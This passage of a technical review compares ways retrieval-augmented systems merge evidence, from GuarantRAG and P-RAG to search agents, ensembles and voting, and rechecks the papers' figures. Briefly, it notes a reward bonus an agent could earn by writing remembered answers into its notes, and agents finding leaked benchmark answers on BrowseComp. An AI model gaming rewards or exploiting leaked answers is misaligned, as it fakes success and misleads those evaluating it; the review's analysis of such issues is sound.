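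InternVL differs from the other models in more than size, so we can't be sure what caused the improvement. A much larger set of models appears in the tests of GuarantRAG, which writes one draft from memory and one from the passages and then blends them. Zhao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary prompt for the same models and the same retriever, averaging over five question sets:

| Model | One prompt | GuarantRAG | Gain |
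|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 74.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 75.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.8 | 81.4 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 82.9 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.7 | 80.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.5 | 79.3 | 4.8 |

In these figures, GuarantRAG's advantage shrinks as the model's capacity grows, although Zhao and colleagues write that it increases. Stronger models may already use the passages well, or the cause may be that the larger models ran the less accurate version of GuarantRAG that works through an online interface. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. Models from three different developers also gained almost exactly the same amount, which is odd.

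Besides combining evidence differently from the ordinary prompt, GuarantRAG skips retrieval for some questions and adds a specially trained model. The score averages five measures, four of which compare wording or meaning with a reference text, so it doesn't reflect factual accuracy alone. On Natural Questions with Qwen3-8B, GuarantRAG raised exact match from 38.6 to 51.8 and word overlap from 72.3 to 83.2.

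The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of fusion method. GPT-4o with no passages averaged 75.0, slightly above GuarantRAG with Qwen3-8B.

### Merging the same two drafts

Another experiment in the GuarantRAG paper is better controlled because it keeps both drafts fixed and changes only how Qwen3-8B merges them. Over three question sets, putting both drafts in one prompt averaged 67.6, and GuarantRAG's joint decoding averaged 71.7. The inputs are two answers rather than several passages, so the experiment tests the last step of an answer-level system, not the three levels themselves.

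An ordinary prompt with the original passages averaged 58.6 on the same three sets. Replacing the passages with the two drafts therefore accounts for 9.0 points of the improvement, and changing how the model merges the drafts accounts for the other 4.1.

The merging prompt may also have been a weak baseline. It asked for a response that "combines the best aspects of both" drafts, with no guidance on which to trust when they disagree. One draft comes from the model's memory and the other from retrieved evidence, so an instruction to prefer the evidence for names and dates could well have helped.

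Zhao and colleagues write that joint decoding beats a third method, which merges the drafts through an attention mechanism, by 2.7 points on average, but their table shows a difference of 0.7 (71.7 against 71.0).

Even that difference may not be real. The table gives joint decoding a score of 76.4 on Natural Questions, but elsewhere the paper lists the five measures for the same system and question set as 51.8, 83.2, 61.4, 88.7 and 86.9, which average 74.4. Recalculating all three question sets this way would lower joint decoding to 71.0, level with the attention mechanism, and reduce its lead over the merging prompt to 3.4 points.

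The paper's significance tests don't settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues report p-values below 0.002 for GuarantRAG's gains over other systems. They used a bootstrap, which recalculates a difference on random redraws of the test data. They report ten redraws, which is too few to produce p-values that small, so either that number is a misprint or the p-values are wrong.

### How the scoring affects the results

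Corallo and Papotti counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. If the reference were "1937", "1936 or 1937" would pass. Cao and colleagues required an exact match, so even "It opened in 1937" would fail. The first rule favours longer answers and the second favours shorter ones. If two fusion methods lead the same model to write answers of different lengths, their scores can differ even when they get the same facts right.

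Neither rule penalises a false statement next to the correct answer. This matters little for a five-word answer, but a full paragraph might contain the right year and three invented details. GuarantRAG's hallucination rate comes closer to measuring such errors. Annotators checked every claim in an answer against the retrieved documents, and GuarantRAG cut the share of unsupported claims from 32.6% to 15.7% with Qwen3-8B. But a true claim that the documents don't mention also counts as a hallucination, so the rate measures faithfulness to the documents rather than factual accuracy.

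Accuracy scores also include answers that came from the model's memory. On Natural Questions, the original RAG model answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of its retrieved passages contained the answer. Two fusion methods can look more similar than they are because both get some questions right without using the passages.

### Tuned methods and untuned baselines

Researchers proposing one of the methods ran each of these experiments, and they usually tuned their own method more carefully than the alternatives. Corallo and Papotti tried seven values of γ, the weight PCED gives to the retriever's scores, and chose 2.5. They tested these values on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which are also in their main comparison. With Llama on Natural Questions, the score was 75 at the lowest value and 87 at the highest. That 12-point range is twice PCED's six-point lead over the single prompt.

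PCED's result also depends on which relevance scores it uses. On MuSiQue with Llama, it scored 14 with keyword-style scores and 21 with embedding similarity. The single prompt scored 16, so PCED beat it only with embedding similarity.

The single prompt had no comparable adjustments. Corallo and Papotti tested it with the top passage and with all 90, but with no number in between. Mistral scored 38 on QUEST with one passage and 19 with 90, so it might well have done better with 10 or 20 than with either. The number of passages matters much less for PCED.

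Kim and colleagues set RMCD's temperature, which controls how sharply it separates relevant articles from irrelevant ones, to 1.75 for InfoSeek and 3.0 for Encyclopedic-VQA. They report that RMCD beat the other methods regardless of the settings. They used the same settings for all five models, which limits the risk that they tuned RMCD to each model separately. The other multi-article methods used five articles throughout, even though the weaker models did better with one article.

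Model size affects the comparison in a similar way. The largest model in the three-way tests has 38 billion parameters, and the largest in the text-only tests is Mistral-Nemo, which Corallo and Papotti list at 13 billion. Distractors in a prompt reduce accuracy most in small models, so these tests probably overstate how much a frontier model would gain from reading passages separately. They may also understate the benefit of answer-level fusion, because a small model writes poorer summaries and its confidence in its own answers is less reliable.

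## Systems that combine levels, from hybrids to search agents

A system can use several of the three levels on the same question, which Wu and colleagues call hybrid fusion. In the most common form, the passages stay in the prompt and the system adds a second method, such as merging logits or changing the model's weights. The prompt is a convenient base because it works with any model. Context-aware decoding, Grounded Decoding and Tok-RAG are all hybrids in this sense, since each puts the passages in a prompt and uses the predictions of two runs.

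### Passages in the prompt and in the weights

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) measures what each half of a hybrid contributes. Its method, P-RAG, turns every document into a small change to the model's weights before any question arrives. A language model rewrites the document once and writes three question-answer pairs about it. P-RAG then trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, on this text and leaves the model's own weights *W* alone. When a question arrives, the system retrieves *k* documents as usual and adds their matrices to the weights:

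$$W' = W + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} A_j B_j^{\top}$$

The documents meet in that sum, and each gets the same factor α whatever its rank. The model then answers with the temporary weights *W*′, with or without the documents in its prompt. These are the F1 scores for Llama-3-8B with three documents per question:

| Question set | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
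| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

Across three models and four question sets, the hybrid beat both of its parts in 11 of 12 cases, all but Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2WikiMQA, where the weights alone scored 30.3 and the hybrid 26.3. The extra text that P-RAG trains on doesn't explain the gain, because adding the rewritten documents and question-answer pairs to the prompt lowered Llama's HotpotQA score to 20.0. However, the prompt-only scores are low, and F1 penalises extra words, so training on short question-answer pairs may have helped partly by teaching the model to answer briefly.

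The matrices take 4.72 MB per document, or about 99 terabytes for the 21 million Wikipedia chunks that the original RAG system searched. P-RAG is supposed to make up for this by keeping documents out of the prompt, once a service handles more than twice as many questions as it has documents. The hybrid puts the documents back in the prompt, so it needs both the extra storage and the longer prompts.

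### What a search agent does at each step

P-RAG searches once, whereas a search agent, the model in an agentic RAG system, can search several times and change its search path based on what it finds. Tang and colleagues point out that this ability to adapt distinguishes it from a fixed pipeline, which can also search several times.

This helps with multi-hop questions such as the one about the birthplace of a bridge's designer. An agent can search for the bridge, read that Anna Keller designed it, and then search for her name, so the second query already contains the link between the two passages.

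A search agent keeps the results of every search in the same context, so it does context-level fusion with a prompt that grows at each turn. Li (2026), in *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, describes agents that make more than 30 tool calls over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Li's set-up also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary. The model then relies on that summary for the older results, with the same risk of missing facts as in MapReduce.

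| Step | What the model reads | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads search results | The passages themselves, next to earlier results | Context |
| The system compacts a long history | A summary of earlier turns | Answer |
| A sub-agent reports to a lead agent | A summary of passages that the lead agent hasn't read | Answer |
| Several runs finish in parallel | Complete answers, to vote on or rewrite | Answer |

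None of these steps merges next-token predictions, so they all work with closed models that withhold their logits.

### Training an agent to merge what it finds

Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards good outcomes. If the only reward is for the final answer, Tang and colleagues note, it can't show which searches were useful. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, add rewards for the steps in between. Their system, MultiSearch, works in rounds:

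1. The agent writes three queries, which may rephrase the question, broaden it or split it into parts.
2. The search engine returns three passages for each query, and the system removes duplicates.
3. The agent writes a note that brings together the relevant information.
4. The agent searches again or answers.

The passages stay in the context beside the note, so a fact the note leaves out is still available, whereas in MapReduce it would be lost.

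The main reward is the F1 score of the final answer. The agent earns an extra 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per round, and another 0.1 if the correct answer appears in one of its notes. Both bonuses require a final answer that is at least partly right. The second bonus is based on a simple text match, so the agent can earn it by writing an answer from its parametric knowledge in a note.

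With Qwen2.5-3B, MultiSearch averaged 42.2% exact match over seven question sets. Ordinary RAG with one search scored 27.0%, and Search-R1, an agent that sends one query at a time, scored 31.2%. AutoRefine, which also refines what it retrieves, came closest at 40.5%. Liu and colleagues took most of the other systems' scores from earlier papers.

They also tried other ways of merging the results, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The last row removes the note and both bonuses, so the agent has only the passages:

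| Who merges the results | Average of seven sets | HotpotQA | 2WikiMQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained agent | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.2 |
| A separate model of the same size | 35.5 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| TF-IDF, which picks passages by word overlap with the question | 30.8 | 28.6 | 24.4 |
| Nobody | 38.6 | 39.3 | 32.8 |

Using a separate model to do the merging was worse than not merging. That model receives the question and the documents but not the agent's reasoning, so it could easily drop a name that the agent needs for its next search. It also wasn't trained for the task, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two problems.

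Notes alone raised the average only slightly. When both bonuses were removed, the agent averaged 39.7 with notes and 38.6 without notes, and over 80% of that difference came from 2WikiMQA. The bonuses added another 1.9 points.

### Sub-agents and what they hand over

A lead agent can also divide the searching among sub-agents, which extends MapReduce by letting the workers search. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes sub-agents that search in parallel, each in its own context window, and condense what they find for the lead agent.

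The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal tests. The gain is relative, so a score of 40 would become about 76.

One of the test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed. The question can be split among agents because one company's board doesn't depend on another's, and the lead agent needs only a short list of names. The search for the bridge designer's birthplace can't be split this way, because an agent needs the designer's name before it can look for the biography. theaiengineer reaches the same conclusion in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, that several agents do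 better than one only when the task divides into independent threads.

The system uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. Much of the advantage may therefore come from reading more text. A fair test of the merging would compare the system with a single agent that uses the same number of tokens.

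Newer models also score higher on BrowseComp with several agents. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card for that model, and the others from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic's system cards:

| Claude model | One agent | Several agents | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 44% |

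The benefit grew as the models improved, whereas in the previous section the advantage of token-level methods over a single prompt shrank with stronger models. Stronger models may be better at dividing a task and writing summaries. Anthropic may also have improved the software around the agents or allowed them more tokens. Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released* reports that the multi-agent set-ups gave the best trade-off between score and waiting time, but parallel work can save time while using more tokens.

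More searching also gives a system more chances to find leaked test answers. Anthropic's improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent run of Opus 4.6 and three more in the best single-agent run. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly.

A final score doesn't show how much evidence the summaries left out. Of the results here, the MultiSearch experiment with a separate merger comes closest to measuring this, but its models are much smaller than Claude. Tang and colleagues name two other drawbacks of using several agents, extra communication and duplicated evidence. Duplication can also affect accuracy. If three sub-agents each read a different copy of the mistaken press release about the bridge, the lead agent receives three reports of 1936 that look independent. A single agent with all three copies in its context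 could notice the shared wording.

### Merging the outputs of whole systems

An ensemble gives the same question to several complete RAG systems and merges what they produce. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting RAG Ensemble*, put the outputs of several systems in one prompt and had a model write a new answer. For comparison, the same model also picked the best of the existing answers. The table shows average F1 over four tasks with 500 questions each (trivia, multi-hop questions, multiple-choice science questions and summaries):

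| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| REPLUG (token-level averaging) | 41.4 | 42.3 |
| Search-o1, an agent that relies on prompting | 33.3 | 47.7 |
| R1-Searcher, an agent trained by reinforcement learning | 51.7 | 49.3 |
| Ensemble, picking one answer | 41.4 | 48.2 |
| Ensemble, writing a new answer | 52.4 | 55.1 |

The ensemble that wrote a new answer beat the best single system by 5.8 points with Qwen but by only 0.7 with Llama. Llama's gain came from the trivia questions, where the ensemble scored 72.2 and the best single system 67.1. On the multiple-choice questions and the summaries, the best single system beat the ensemble by more than four points.

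Chen and colleagues explain the benefit through entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If *e*\* is the useful information from all the systems and *e* with the subscript *i* is the useful information from one of them, then for an answer *a* to a question *q*:

$$H(a \mid q, e^*) \le H(a \mid q, e_i)$$

The proof that more useful information never increases uncertainty assumes an ideal model that ignores everything useless, and documents that never contradict each other. Real models fall well short of this ideal. A perfect judge that picked one answer per question would do at least as well as the best single system, but Llama did 10.3 points worse.

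A second experiment isolates the effect of the written answers. Three models answered from the same documents, and a Llama model merged their answers. The result averaged 39.2 F1 over six subject areas. The paper names the merging model as Llama-3-8B in one place and Llama-3.1-8B in another. Answering alone, Llama-3-8B scored 35.6 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7, so merging gained either 3.6 or 5.5 points without any new evidence.

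Scores also rose as the ensemble grew from one system to four, but each score is an average over every possible combination of that size. The gain is therefore measured from the average single system, and anyone who already knows which system is best would gain less.

### Voting over repeated runs

The easiest ensemble to build is one system run several times. Yeh, Ku and colleagues (2026) did this in *KohakuRAG* for the WattBot 2025 Challenge, where systems answer questions about AI's energy use from 32 documents. Numerical answers have to be within 0.1% of the reference. Correct answers make up 75% of the score, citations 15%, and declining to answer when the evidence is missing 10%.

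KohakuRAG samples several answers to the same question and takes a majority vote. It discards blank answers first, unless every run is blank, because unnecessary blanks were the most common type of error. These are the scores with GPT-oss-120B on the 41 training questions:

| Runs | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks count as votes | 0.799 | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.884 |
| Blanks discarded | 0.799 | 0.886 | 0.894 | 0.895 |

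Nine runs add about five correct answers, most of them by the fifth run. Voting removes errors that vary from run to run. If the search misses a document, every run that relies on that search lacks the same evidence, and more votes don't help.

Discarding blanks also has a risk that grows with the number of runs. Suppose the documents don't contain the answer and each run has a 10% chance of inventing one. With nine runs, the chance that at least one invents an answer is 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%, and the system then returns an invented answer even if the other eight runs were blank. If blanks counted as votes, the system would almost never return an invented answer in this case. Discarding blanks suits WattBot better than a medical or legal service, because wrongly blank answers were the larger problem in WattBot.

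Voting could also pair the winning answer with sources from a run that gave a different answer. The best of the five voting rules chose the answer first and took citations only from the runs that agreed with it, though its lead was too small to be significant.

Yeh and colleagues say that computation grows in proportion to the number of runs. However, runs with an identical prompt could share its KV cache and repeat only the generation.

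The winning entry combined five configurations, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-oss-120B, and scored 0.861 on the hidden part of the test. A single run of Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.839. With about 96 hidden questions, that difference amounts to roughly three correct answers.
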